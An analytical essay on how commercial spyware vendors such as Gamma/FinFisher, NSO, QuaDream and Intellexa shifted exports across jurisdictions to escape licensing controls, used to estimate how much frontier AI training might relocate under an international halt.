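# How spyware vendors moved to permissive countries, and whether AI training would do the same under a halt

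## What is controlled, by whom, and where the controls stop

Spyware is software that gives its operator access to a phone or computer without the user's consent, to watch the user or extract data. To install it remotely, the operator needs an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to get into the device. A few dozen vendors develop and sell these tools, mostly to governments. The best known are NSO Group of Israel, which makes Pegasus, and Intellexa, a group with companies in several European countries, which sells Predator. Since about 2012, governments have licensed, blacklisted and sanctioned vendors. Some vendors have meanwhile moved exports, legal entities, staff or sales to countries with weaker rules. People who want states to halt training of the most capable AI models face a similar worry, that work stopped in one country will resume in another.

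The buyers are police forces and intelligence agencies. At least 80 countries have bought commercial spyware, according to *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, a market study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Fourteen of the 27 EU member states have bought from NSO Group alone. Large states can build some tools themselves, but most states cannot. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that even well-funded governments buy part of what they use.

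Governments began to restrict the spyware trade after the Arab Spring of 2011, when reports showed that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to states in the region with records of serious abuse. *Looking the Other Way* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) recounts how the United Arab Emirates (UAE) used spyware from two European vendors, Gamma and Hacking Team, against the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor, who is now serving a 15-year sentence. Governments also restrict the trade to protect themselves, because other states' spyware turns up on their own officials' phones. But few want to ban a tool that they buy themselves and consider necessary for national security, so they mostly regulate who may receive it. Export controls take effect only when the product crosses a border.

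### Four kinds of control

Most exporting countries take their control list from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among 42 states on which military and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) should require an export license. Members change the list by consensus and then write the changes into their own law. In December 2013, after proposals from France and the United Kingdom, they added an entry on "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections to extract or change data or, in some cases, take control of the device.

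The entry covers the systems and components that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, as Just Security pointed out, but it does not control the intrusion software itself. Slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement show an attacker's system delivering malicious code to a phone, where the code hides while the attacker operates and everything looks normal to the user. The delivery and command system is what a vendor ships to a police force, so the licence requirement applies to that system.

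It is less clear whether an exploit sold by itself needs a licence. In *Data, Interrupted*, Maurer and Diamond (2015) read the entry as excluding exploits, because they form part of the intrusion software. Some governments disagree, according to the *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026). An official told Bromley and Brockmann that the controls do cover exploits, except when researchers are reporting flaws. Members added that exception to the entry in 2017, after security researchers complained that the original text covered their ordinary work.

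Each member applies the entry at its own speed. The EU added it to its list in 2014. The Federal Register (2015) notice of the American proposal says every member is responsible for adopting the entry "as soon as possible", but the notice appeared seventeen months after the vote. After Google, Symantec and others objected, the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal to reconsider it. The American rule on the 2013 items was not published until October 2021 (GovInfo).

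The Wassenaar list is binding law inside the EU because *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires a licence to export anything in its Annex I, which incorporates the list. The exporter must obtain the licence, and national authorities decide on the applications. For physical goods, the exporter is whoever holds the contract with the foreign customer and has the power to send the goods out of the EU. For software, it is whoever decides to transmit it, or make it available, to someone outside the EU. Authorities must consider the risk that the customer will use the product for repression. In 2017, according to Bromley and Maletta, they issued 16 licences for intrusion-software systems and denied 13.

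Control lists go out of date, so Article 5 of the regulation adds a catch-all clause for surveillance tools that are missing from the list. It covers dual-use products whose specific purpose is to watch people secretly through the data in their computer and phone systems. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the national authority has told it that the item may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a purpose must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. According to SIPRI, the EU's older catch-all clauses covered only weapons of mass destruction, military uses in embargoed states and parts for illegally exported arms. Article 5 therefore extended the controls on paper, but as of March 2026 Bromley and Brockmann knew of no case in which an authority or an exporter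 had triggered it.

Israel belongs to neither system and runs its own. Its Defense Export Control Law refers to the Wassenaar lists, as Maurer and Diamond note, and vendors need the government's permission to export from Israel. The government can therefore open or close markets to them, and in 2021 it cut the number of countries to which they may sell.

The United States also licenses exports, but its best-known measures on spyware single out particular vendors. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that may receive US goods, software and technology only under a licence. In November 2021 the department added two Israeli vendors, NSO Group and Candiru, along with a Russian and a Singaporean supplier. In July 2023 it added four Intellexa companies, in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. The licence requirement applies to anyone who wants to supply NSO with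 American products, but it does not stop NSO from selling Pegasus wherever Israel allows.

Treasury sanctions are harsher. They freeze the target's assets and forbid US persons to deal with the target, and they can apply to individuals as well as companies. Between March and September 2024, the Treasury sanctioned people and companies connected to Intellexa. Relocating can change a vendor's licensing requirements, which depend on where it exports from, but it does not remove a listing or a sanction, because those apply to the vendor by name.

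### Where the controls stop

The basic weakness, according to Bromley and Maletta, is that many of these provisions apply only in countries that have put them into national law, so a company can escape them by moving to one that has not. Their survey suggests that there are fewer such countries than one might expect. They identified 188 companies in 31 states that make spyware or other surveillance tools. At least 64 states, including at least 22 that are not Wassenaar members, apply the Wassenaar list, and those 64 host 95 per cent of the companies.

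A state that applies the list, however, commits only to requiring a licence application, and it can approve every one it receives. A smaller group of 43 states has promised to use export controls to prevent misuse, either as EU members or by signing one of three voluntary texts: the Code of Conduct of the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative (2023), a US-led joint statement on commercial spyware (2023), and the Code of Practice of the Pall Mall Process, a British-French initiative (2025). These states host 68 per cent of the companies.

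Both percentages cover all 188 companies, which make seven kinds of product, including the interception systems that telephone networks install to comply with police requests and the forensic tools that read data off a phone. Only 43 of the companies make spyware. According to the survey's table of locations, 41 of those 43 are in states that apply the list, and the other two are in China. Only 20, or 47 per cent, are in states that have made the promise, so the promise covers a much smaller share of spyware makers than of the 188 companies as a whole. Of the 21 spyware makers in states that apply the list but have not made the promise, 19 are in Israel, India, the UAE and Singapore.

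| State | Spyware makers | Wassenaar member | EU member | Voluntary text signed | Basis of national controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 11 | No | No | None | Wassenaar list, adopted nationally |
| India | 5 | Yes | No | None | Wassenaar list, as a member |
| UAE | 2 | No | No | None | EU list, adopted nationally |
| Singapore | 1 | No | No | None | EU list, adopted nationally |
| Cyprus | 1 | No | Yes | None | EU regulation |
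| North Macedonia | 1 | No | No | 2023 Code of Conduct | EU list, adopted nationally |

The survey assigns each company to one state, normally that of its main production site, and leaves out sales offices and subsidiaries, so a vendor with entities in five countries appears only once. This is sensible for judging which licensing office should be in charge, but it hides the corporate structures that make relocation easy.

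A vendor can get around export controls without leaving the countries that apply them. Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's licences, and the arrangement recommends a human rights test for conventional weapons but not for dual-use goods. EU states share stricter rules but still make their own licensing decisions. Spyware is not on Annex IV of the EU regulation, the short list of items that need a licence even for transfer between member states, so a vendor can usually move its tools to another member state without a licence and export from there. Human Rights Watch obtained licensing records through freedom of information requests and found exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda.

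Some of this unevenness comes from weak enforcement capacity. Spyware is transferred electronically, and Bromley and Maletta note that smaller states may lack the forensic skill to police such transfers. States also disagree in good faith about the law. If a vendor keeps its software on a cloud server and the customer only logs in, states differ on whether an export has taken place and who the exporter was.

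A licence rule binds the exporter, which is usually a company. Engineers can emigrate and take their experience to a new firm, whose sales from its new home are not exports from the old country. The EU regulation also covers brokers, and technical help that an EU resident gives in a third country, but Articles 6 and 8 limit those rules to the purposes of the older catch-all clauses, such as weapons of mass destruction and military use under an embargo. Those purposes do not include repression, so a broker in the EU who arranges a spyware sale between two outside countries, for use by an ordinary police force, generally needs no licence under those articles.

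Entity listings have a similar limit, because they don't cover a new company with the same founders and a different name until the Commerce Department adds it. There is a lot to track. The Atlantic Council's dataset links 435 entities in 42 countries, of which only 49 are vendors. The rest are subsidiaries, partner firms, suppliers, holding companies, investors and 179 individuals. Patterns in the data include founders who start one vendor after another, vendors that keep changing their identity, and "strategic jurisdiction hopping" (the study's term).

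### Halting frontier training

Frontier training is the training of AI models at least as capable as any yet built. A coordinated halt would be an agreement among several states to stop it within their jurisdictions, permanently or until stated conditions are met. Its advocates fear that developers will build systems far more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban new training runs using more than 10^24 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times that many. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone,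 the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two powers without enforcement elsewhere would probably hold for a couple of years.

A halt could also begin only after a trigger, such as a dangerous level of hacking ability. States would agree in advance to stop frontier training once models could, for instance, find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help. Nobody would give anything up until the danger was concrete, but the trigger would be hard to measure in time. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run before it starts, but can find out how well a model hacks only by testing it once it exists. Scher and colleagues base their training limits on compute and use no trigger of this kind.

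Under either design, some states might stay out, some members might enforce the halt badly, and researchers could emigrate. A halt therefore raises the question of what share of the AI training it suppresses at home would reappear abroad because of it. Spyware controls have raised the same question for more than a decade.

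## Exporting from another country

An export licence rule applies to whatever leaves one particular country, so a vendor can keep its owners and engineers where they are and export from somewhere else. When the vendor learns that its product needs a licence at home, it applies for one in a second country where it already has an office, or it has a foreign affiliate sign the contract and make the delivery. Officials in the first country receive no application, so they lose their means of learning who the customer is and what it is buying.

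The best-documented example is Gamma, a British group that sold a set of spyware tools called FinFisher. Over about three years, it tried at least two ways of exporting from another country.

### Gamma in Britain and Switzerland

In the summer of 2012, Gamma asked the British government whether it needed a licence to export FinSpy, its program for taking over computers and phones. FinSpy had already been on the market for six years, according to Privacy International, a campaign group that was investigating the company. In August the government answered that FinSpy required a licence for all destinations outside the EU because it was designed to use controlled cryptography (IFEX, 2012).

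The decision therefore rested on an old rule about encryption. The Wassenaar list did not yet have an entry for intrusion software, so FinSpy was classified by the encryption it used to protect its own data, without regard to how it spied on phone users.

The answer meant that Gamma would have to apply separately for each country, but it did not forbid any sale. The government told Privacy International that it had received no such applications. Privacy International then sent a 186-page dossier to HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, which also enforces export controls, and asked it to investigate. The authority refused to say whether it was investigating. In May 2014 the High Court ruled this blanket refusal unlawful and ordered the authority to reconsider. The ruling covered only disclosure, not whether Gamma had broken export law.

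By then Gamma had already tried to export from Switzerland. In September 2013 Privacy International learned from a Swiss newspaper that the company, which had sales premises just outside Bern, had applied for Swiss export licences. Other companies had applied too, and Swiss authorities had received some 15 applications for surveillance technology. Several of Gamma's business partners were already in the country. Elaman, a German company that resold Gamma's products, had run part of its operations from Switzerland since 2011, and Dreamlab, whose monitoring system could deploy FinFisher, had kept a base in Bern since 2004.

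Switzerland belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it had export controls. If the law drew Gamma there, the appeal was its limited grounds for refusing an export. Switzerland regulated weapons under one statute and dual-use goods under another, and only the weapons statute expressly allowed officials to refuse an export because it might lead to repression. The export authority maintained that it had no such power over surveillance technology. Privacy International disagreed in *Gamma attempting to export surveillance tech out of Switzerland*. It pointed out that the dual-use statute required refusal where an export would violate international agreements, and argued that Switzerland's human rights commitments were enough to meet that test. Still, vendors applying in Bern faced officials who believed they could not refuse on human rights grounds.

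Bromley and Maletta connect FinFisher's later departure to the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software. But Wassenaar members adopted those controls in December 2013, at least three months after Gamma had applied in Switzerland. The only new restriction Gamma had faced by then was the British decision of August 2012, which Britain made on its own under the encryption rule. Gamma may have seen the Wassenaar controls coming, and its partners' Swiss offices gave it another reason to look there. On the timing alone, though, a national licensing decision is more likely to have been the first trigger.

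### What the Swiss review stopped

The Swiss government responded to the publicity by opening a review, and postponed all decisions on surveillance exports during it. By March 2014 the companies had withdrawn every application to export spyware or internet monitoring systems. Industry sources told the newspaper that Gamma was one of these companies, according to Privacy International's *Surveillance companies ditch Switzerland, but further action needed*.

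A freedom of information request later forced the government to publish its licensing records. They list 13 destinations for the withdrawn applications: Ethiopia, Indonesia, Yemen, Qatar, Malaysia, Namibia, Oman, Russia, Chad, Taiwan, Turkmenistan, the UAE and China. The list pools all the companies, so it does not show which destinations were Gamma's, but its overlap with earlier findings of FinSpy is suggestive. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Government ramps up controls on FinSpy surveillance software* (September 2012) named six places where, according to Privacy International, researchers had found FinSpy. The Swiss list includes four of them (Turkmenistan, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Qatar) and the UAE, which contains a fifth, Dubai.

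Privacy International counted the withdrawals as exports that did not go ahead. That is true of exports from Switzerland, but the group had warned in 2014 that the companies would look for another country. The Swiss records cannot show whether vendors then supplied the same customers from elsewhere, and without knowing that, nobody can calculate a leakage rate.

The warning system also had a gap. Wassenaar members tell one another when they deny a dual-use licence for export to a non-member, which should make it harder for a vendor to move a rejected sale to another country. But Gamma had not applied for a licence in Britain, and the Swiss applicants withdrew before the authorities decided, so Gamma could give up on both countries without leaving a denial for officials in a third to find.

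### FinFisher in Munich

Privacy International found that Gamma also had offices registered in Lebanon, the UAE and Singapore, and an offshore entity in the British Virgin Islands, though it could not establish whether the offices were more than registered addresses. With a few exceptions, British law did not control sales of dual-use goods by the foreign subsidiaries of British companies. In 2013 Gamma's German subsidiary closed and reopened as FinFisher GmbH. The new company was formally entirely separate from Gamma, but the two exhibited together at a Paris arms fair that year.

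Bromley and Maletta repeat a report that FinFisher then moved its intrusion-software work to offices in states outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. They rely on a Privacy International article and a Swiss newspaper story from 2015, and do not name the states. But the German criminal case is far more detailed, and suggests that the business never really left Munich.

The EU's version of the intrusion-software control took effect at the start of 2015, and from then on FinFisher needed permission to sell to most countries outside the EU. WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023) reports that, according to the Munich public prosecutor, the licence requirement threatened the group's existence, and its managers used a network of foreign companies to make it look as if sales outside the EU were continuing legally. The prosecutor says the managers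 actually controlled all of those companies from Munich.

For customers outside the EU and a group of close partner countries, the managers allegedly handled the paperwork through a company in Bulgaria and did not get a licence. At the end of January 2015, four weeks after the rule took effect, the group signed a €5.04 million contract to supply Turkey with software, hardware, technical support and training. The contract named the Bulgarian company as the seller and listed the recipient as a "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara, which did not exist. According to the prosecutor, the actual customer was the Turkish intelligence service.

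Bulgaria is in the EU, so the same licence requirement applied there. If the managers in Munich decided to send the software, a Bulgarian signature did not exempt them from German export controls. On the prosecutor's account, then, the group had made the exports look as if they had moved to Bulgaria when legally they had not.

Turkish targets, rather than licensing officials, brought the sale to light. In the summer of 2017, FinSpy turned up on a fake website of the Turkish opposition movement, disguised as an app for people joining anti-government demonstrations. Technical analysis showed that this version dated from after the licence requirement began. *Illegal Spyware Exports*, by the German civil liberties organisation GFF, reports that the German government confirmed in June 2019 that it had issued no export permits for intrusion software since the requirement took effect. If FinFisher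 had exported the program from Germany, it had done so without permission. GFF and three partner groups filed a criminal complaint in July 2019.

Investigators searched FinFisher's offices in Germany and Romania in October 2020, according to ECCHR, a human rights law centre in Berlin that had joined the complaint. Prosecutors later seized the companies' accounts, and FinFisher filed for insolvency in March 2022. In May 2023, prosecutors charged four former managing directors with intentionally violating the licensing requirements. According to *Germany* (2023), a note on the case by the law firm Duane Morris, the inquiry needed help from Sweden, Cyprus, Malaysia, Bulgaria and Romania.

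Seven years passed between the Turkish contract and the insolvency, which is slow for a rule meant to apply before delivery. Prosecutors could eventually close the business because its managers, offices and bank accounts were still within reach. A vendor that had moved those as well would have been much harder to stop.

FinFisher's alleged scheme also depended on the law restricting the spyware's export but not its development. Under a coordinated halt, frontier training itself would be illegal, so a developer would gain little by having an affiliate sign its contracts. It would have to run the training in another country, although its managers could try to direct the work from home, as the prosecutor says FinFisher's managers did.

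### Amesys and its Dubai sales company

The French company Amesys split its business differently, with development at home and sales abroad. Its product, Eagle, copied the internet traffic of an entire country into a database that the security services could search for emails, online calls and chat messages. It was not spyware in the sense used here, because it did not break into devices. Amesys sold the technology to Muammar Gaddafi's Libyan government in 2007. In 2011 two human rights organisations filed a complaint in France accusing the company and its executives of complicity in torture.

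DFRLab's *Markets Matter*, a study from a research group at the Atlantic Council, traces what followed. By 2013 a new French company, Nexa Technologies, had taken over the development of Eagle. A sister company, Advanced Middle East Systems, opened in Dubai that year to sell Nexa's products, and a Czech research arm followed in 2015. Nexa built a successor to Eagle called Cerebro, and the group sold it to the governments of Egypt, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. (Nexa later entered a sales alliance with Intellexa.)

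The dates do not fit well with the idea that the Dubai company, Advanced Middle East Systems, was set up to evade export controls. It opened around or before December 2013, when Wassenaar members adopted controls on network surveillance systems and intrusion software, and the EU version came later. The owners had other reasons to open it. The Libyan scandal gave them a reason to distance future sales from the old name, and Dubai made commercial sense because three of the five governments that bought Cerebro are Arab states, including the UAE.

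Once the control existed, a sales company outside the EU could have been useful, though it is hard to say how useful. Cerebro combined hardware and software, and signing a contract in Dubai would not by itself have removed the need for a French licence if people in France decided to send the software.

The Egyptian sales also came before a French court, despite the Dubai company. In 2021 a Paris court indicted four executives for complicity in torture over the use of the group's technology in Libya and Egypt. The cases were still open in May 2026, according to Human Rights Watch, and the executives deny the charges. The charges were brought under ordinary criminal law, so they depend on whether someone in France helped a foreign government commit a crime, not on where the product crossed a border.

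### Vupen's move to the United States

Vupen, a French company, sold exploits. Governments and other customers paid for access to its research through subscriptions thought to start at $100,000. Vupen closed in 2015, and its founders opened another exploit business, Zerodium, in the United States.

The move by Vupen's founders to the United States looks like an escape from the EU control, which had taken effect that January. Sorting countries by Wassenaar membership hides the advantage of this move, because the United States is a member too. It had voted for the control but did not put it into force during Zerodium's first six years.

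That gap gave the founders an opportunity to avoid export rules, but it doesn't show that this was their motive. It was unclear whether the control covered exploits sold on their own, so they may have had little to avoid. They also had commercial reasons to move. While Vupen was still French, its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, said that it was setting up an office in London. TechWeekEurope's *Exploit Merchant Vupen Plots London Base*, which reported the plan, suggested that Vupen might try to sell to British intelligence. American agencies would have been at least as attractive as customers. The timing alone doesn't show how much the move was due to customers and how much to export rules.

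An exploit business is cheap to set up in a new country. Tsyrklevich's *Hacking Team* uses leaked emails to describe how the Italian spyware vendor of that name found its suppliers. One was a Russian freelancer with no company, who sold it Adobe Flash exploits for $35,000 to $45,000 each. Another was a researcher it met at a conference in Singapore in April 2014. By August he had founded his own firm there and signed a one-year consulting agreement worth about $60,000. In April 2015 he had a working Windows exploit ready to deliver.

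DFRLab argues that companies are less likely to shop between jurisdictions when moving is difficult. It suggests that governments make moving harder, for example by requiring a departing company to disclose where it is going and why. This might slow a spyware vendor that has offices, support staff and long contracts, but it would do little to stop one skilled person who can start again within months.

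### Vendors that stayed

Hacking Team itself stayed in Italy, although it seemed to have strong reasons to leave. Its spyware, like Gamma's, had been found on the devices of activists and journalists. In 2016 the Italian government revoked its global export licence, so it needed individual approval for sales outside the EU. The company later changed owners and became Memento Labs, which is also Italian.

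Part of the explanation may be that Hacking Team could still sell inside the EU after losing its global licence, and could apply case by case to sell elsewhere. Tsyrklevich found that the early reports of abuse did no material harm to the company's relations with exploit suppliers and even brought in some new business by raising its profile.

Other companies also chose to comply, according to Bromley and Maletta. One EU producer of network surveillance systems saw advantages in being subject to export controls, including possibly more political and economic support from its own government. This is only one unnamed company, and its product is not spyware, but its reasoning is plausible for any vendor that sells to states, since such a vendor may want its government's backing abroad.

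Vendors could also stay because governments granted them export licences. According to figures collected by Bromley and Maletta, EU member states issued 90 licences for intrusion-software systems between 2015 and 2021. Some of these probably covered tools for testing a client's own defences rather than spyware.

Germany said in June 2019 that it had issued no permits for intrusion software since the start of 2015, so all 61 of the EU licences from 2015 to 2018 must have come from other member states. It did not say whether officials had refused applications or had received none. Either way, a German vendor had less reason than some of its competitors to expect that it could export legally from home. That may help explain why FinFisher allegedly exported from another country and Hacking Team did not, although two companies are too few to settle the question.

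### Switzerland changes its law

The 2014 withdrawals solved Switzerland's immediate problem but did not change the law, so a vendor could have applied again the next day. The review had not stopped all surveillance exports either. During 2014 Switzerland granted 21 licences for mobile phone monitoring equipment, 14 of them for temporary export, probably for trade fairs and demonstrations. The approved destinations included Ethiopia, Indonesia and Qatar, which were also named in the withdrawn applications.

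The rules changed only after another case. In the summer of 2014 Privacy International and the Swiss magazine *WOZ* discovered that NeoSoft, a Zurich company, was trying to sell phone monitoring equipment to the Rapid Action Battalion, a Bangladeshi police unit that Human Rights Watch had called a death squad. Ten members of the battalion were staying in a Zurich hotel that NeoSoft had booked. The authorities referred the company for prosecution. The prosecutor eventually dropped the case for lack of proof that the visitors had received formal training, but the export did not go ahead.

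In May 2015 the Swiss government adopted an ordinance that requires officials to refuse an export licence for internet or mobile surveillance technology if there is reason to believe that the final recipient will use it for repression. According to Privacy International's *Swiss moves to curb surveillance exports an example to the EU*, the rule covers spyware, phone interception equipment, internet monitoring systems and any other surveillance technology on the Wassenaar list. It applies to brokering as well as exports.

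Two features make the ordinance stronger than most such rules. It requires officials to refuse, whereas EU law only requires them to consider the risk of repression. Its standard of proof, "reason to believe", is also easier for officials to meet. In many countries an exporter can challenge a refusal in court, and Bromley and Maletta note that the government may then have to show a risk that the product would have contributed to a serious violation. This is difficult with spyware, because its link to an arrest or a beating is less direct than a weapon's.

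Switzerland could act fairly quickly, within about 20 months of the first reports, and it had little to lose from Gamma's departure. Gamma had a sales office there, and its German company was in Munich. A state that had attracted a vendor's engineers and tax payments would have had more to lose.

Ten years later, Bromley and Maletta found six makers of surveillance technology in Switzerland. All six produce phone interception equipment, and none produces spyware. This is consistent with the ordinance having worked, but their survey leaves out sales offices, and a sales office is all Gamma is known to have had near Bern.

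## Using member states that enforce weakly

FinFisher's managers allegedly named a Bulgarian company on a contract and did not get a licence. A more careful vendor could set up in a lenient EU country and apply there. A licence from one member state is valid throughout the EU, and each state makes its own licensing decisions, so the vendor needs to find only one lenient authority.

A country with no controls would be even less trouble, but an EU company has commercial advantages, including many nearby customers. According to the European Parliament's *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023), it is safe to assume that authorities in every member state use spyware, and an EU vendor can usually supply them without an export licence. The Parliament also named Luxembourg as a banking hub for spyware companies and Ireland as the source of favourable tax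 arrangements for one large vendor. A licence from an EU government lets a vendor present itself to banks and foreign police forces as a regulated business.

A halt on frontier training that left enforcement to each member state would create a similar incentive. A developer might look for the member with the weakest enforcement rather than a country outside the agreement, because it could then keep trading with the other members.

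### How an EU licence is granted

The vendor applies to the authority in the member state where it is established. It can ask for an individual licence, which covers one end-user in one country, or a global licence, which can cover several products and destinations. A global licence requires the company to have an internal compliance programme. Otherwise, states decide for themselves how these licences work, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

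Officials then consider what the customer might do with the product. EU states have agreed to refuse a licence for weapons if there is a clear risk that they will be used for internal repression. For dual-use goods going to armed forces or police, states only have to consider the same criteria. Bromley and Maletta add that the EU's guidance on these criteria concentrates on military equipment and does not explain how to judge the human rights risks of spyware.

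Before approving a sale, officials must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical one. If so, they must consult that state, but they can still approve the sale if they explain why. Governments also share information on their approvals and denials, and their specialists meet in a Surveillance Technology Expert Group. Other governments may therefore notice that a member is lenient, but they cannot veto its licences.

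The duty to consult arises only after a refusal, so a vendor that applies first in a lenient state never triggers it. Annex IV does not cover spyware, so a vendor can usually move its tools from a stricter member state to a lenient one without telling officials in either country. Bromley and Maletta recommend adding more surveillance tools to the annex.

A state's written law is a poor guide to whether it is lenient. Article 5(3) of the regulation lets a state go further than the ordinary catch-all clause by requiring a licence for unlisted surveillance items as soon as the exporter has grounds to suspect that the customer will use them for repression. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), nine member states and part of Belgium had adopted this stricter rule by May 2026. Bulgaria is one of the nine. Cyprus and Greece have not adopted it, but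 neither have Germany, France and Spain.

Enforcement also takes staff. In 2024, by the Commission's count, the member states together had the equivalent of 415 full-time employees administering controls on all dual-use goods, from nuclear equipment to lasers. That averages about 15 per state.

### NSO's affiliates in Bulgaria and Cyprus

Circles is a surveillance company that exports from Bulgaria. According to Human Rights Watch, it reportedly sells a system that exploits weaknesses in the international phone network to track phones, intercept communications and, in some cases, infect phones with spyware. In 2014 an American private equity firm reportedly took control of Circles and NSO Group for a combined $250 million and merged them.

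In 2019 Novalpina Capital, the investment firm that then owned NSO, said Bulgaria and Cyprus had granted NSO export licences. Bromley and Maletta note that both governments denied this. The claim and the denials could both be literally true if the licences were in the names of NSO's affiliates. There is some evidence for this in Bulgaria, where the affiliate Circles reportedly held an export licence that expired in 2023. The economy ministry's public data now list Circles as licensed from 2023 to 2028, so Bulgaria renewed its permission about two years after the United States blacklisted NSO.

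The scope of this permission is unclear. Human Rights Watch also describes Circles as "registered to export", so the permission may be a general one to trade rather than approval of particular sales. The permission is not evidence that NSO ever exported Pegasus from Bulgaria.

It is also unclear whether NSO was trying to avoid Israeli licensing. It acquired its Bulgarian affiliate by merging with Circles, whose product complemented Pegasus, and that is enough to explain the deal. Owning a company with its own EU export licence may still have been useful later, when Israel cut the number of countries its vendors could sell to.

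### QuaDream's sales company in Cyprus

The purpose of InReach, a Cypriot company, is much better documented because its business partner, QuaDream, took it to court. QuaDream was an Israeli competitor of NSO that closed in 2023. *Sweet QuaDreams* (2023), a study by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, draws on the file from the district court in Limassol.

QuaDream told the court that InReach existed solely to promote QuaDream's products outside Israel. The two companies had signed a consortium agreement in July 2017, on QuaDream's initiative, and InReach was registered in Cyprus that September. QuaDream was to receive 92 per cent of the revenue from sales of its products, and InReach 8 per cent.

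According to QuaDream, InReach stopped passing on this share, starting with an invoice from June 2019. QuaDream also accused InReach of trying to divert customers' payments to a secret Swiss bank account. In May 2020 QuaDream claimed about $6.1 million and asked the court to freeze InReach's assets, which the court did. If the $6.1 million was the unpaid 92 per cent, InReach had sold about $6.6 million worth of QuaDream's products in less than a year.

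An Israeli businessman living in the United States owned all of InReach through another Cypriot company. But a QuaDream shareholder worked as InReach's finance manager and had signing rights over the account that received customers' payments, until InReach dismissed her in April 2020. QuaDream could therefore supervise the money without appearing in InReach's ownership records.

*NSO rival Quadream in talks with Moroccan gov't*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, described how the arrangement let QuaDream employ experienced engineers near Tel Aviv while selling through a company out of sight of the defence ministry, which licenses Israeli exports. Citizen Lab also suspects that the partnership may have been designed to evade export controls. It found that in July 2017 the future finance manager had asked in a Facebook group for an expert on "indirect" exporting. This fits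 the suspicion, but the phrase is also an ordinary business term for selling abroad through a middleman, and QuaDream told the court that the purpose was to sell its products.

Even if QuaDream sold through InReach, a Cypriot company, it would normally have needed Israeli permission to send the software to Cyprus, and InReach would have needed a Cypriot licence to export it from the EU. But InReach could have supplied other EU governments without an EU licence. Citizen Lab traced QuaDream systems to operators in ten countries, four of them in the EU (Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania). It did not establish which of these sales, if any, went through InReach, and it cautions that QuaDream may have had other distributors.

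Other companies with Israeli owners used Cyprus. Cypriot export records reported by The Jerusalem Post show that Coralco Tech, a Singapore company with an Israeli owner, sold phone-monitoring equipment to Bangladesh's military in 2019. Five years earlier, a Swiss company had failed to complete a similar sale to a Bangladeshi police unit after journalists and campaigners exposed it. The 2019 sale shows that a buyer in Bangladesh could still get such equipment through an EU country, although the companies and customers were different, so the blocked sale itself did not move to Cyprus.

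### The European Parliament's inquiry

In March 2022 the European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, known as PEGA, to investigate the use of Pegasus and similar spyware. The Dutch member Sophie in 't Veld drafted its report. According to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus is export hub for surveillance industry* (2022), her draft described Cyprus as "an important European export hub for the surveillance industry". She found that the country had strong laws on paper but applied them inconsistently. Her main example was Cyprus's handling of a 2019 scandal over an Israeli surveillance van.

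The committee adopted its report in May 2023 by 30 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. It concluded that breaches of EU law or poor administration had probably occurred in Cyprus, according to *PEGA*, by the Cypriot news site CBN. Parliament's summary named Cyprus and Bulgaria as export hubs for spyware. According to the Cyprus Mail's *Authorities not cooperating in Pega report committee says* (2023), In 't Veld said there were sufficient indications of illegal exports from those two countries and from Greece. She conceded that there was no proof for Cyprus, and blamed this on the authorities' refusal to cooperate.

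The committee had little power to obtain proof. It received few or no answers when it asked national authorities about buying and using spyware, and several governments argued that the matter fell under national security and therefore outside EU law. On exports, the three governments responded differently:

- Bulgaria had already denied licensing NSO, and did so before the inquiry began.
- Cyprus had also denied licensing NSO. During the inquiry it was preparing changes to its export rules, which Defence ReDefined, a Cypriot defence news site, reported were due in 2023.
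- Greece admitted in December 2022 that it had licensed Intellexa, which had companies in both Greece and Cyprus, to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar.

The Greek admission is the clearest evidence that a member state was lenient. A government that applied the EU's control list permitted this export, so Intellexa did not have to hide it or leave the EU.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 411 to 97 to recommend that Cyprus review all its spyware licences and repeal them where appropriate. It also asked Cyprus to examine shipments of spyware within the EU, according to CBN's *EP calls on Cyprus to repeal spyware export permits*. These recommendations are not binding, and neither Parliament nor the Commission can revoke a national licence.

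### What governments disclosed to Human Rights Watch

Between November 2024 and February 2026, Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for the surveillance export data they send to the Commission each year, to find out what they had licensed. Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden supplied documents. Eight authorities, two of them for regions of Belgium, replied that they had reported no such exports. Human Rights Watch counts the other 12 requests as denied or, in France's case, ignored. Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, refused. Cyprus was not among the seven states that supplied documents.

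The Netherlands and Slovenia asked the Commission how to respond, and their refusals copied its suggested wording almost exactly. The Dutch government refused even though it already published a version of the data on a ministry website. When Human Rights Watch asked the Commission directly, it also refused, citing, among other reasons, that member states had sent the data through an encrypted system.

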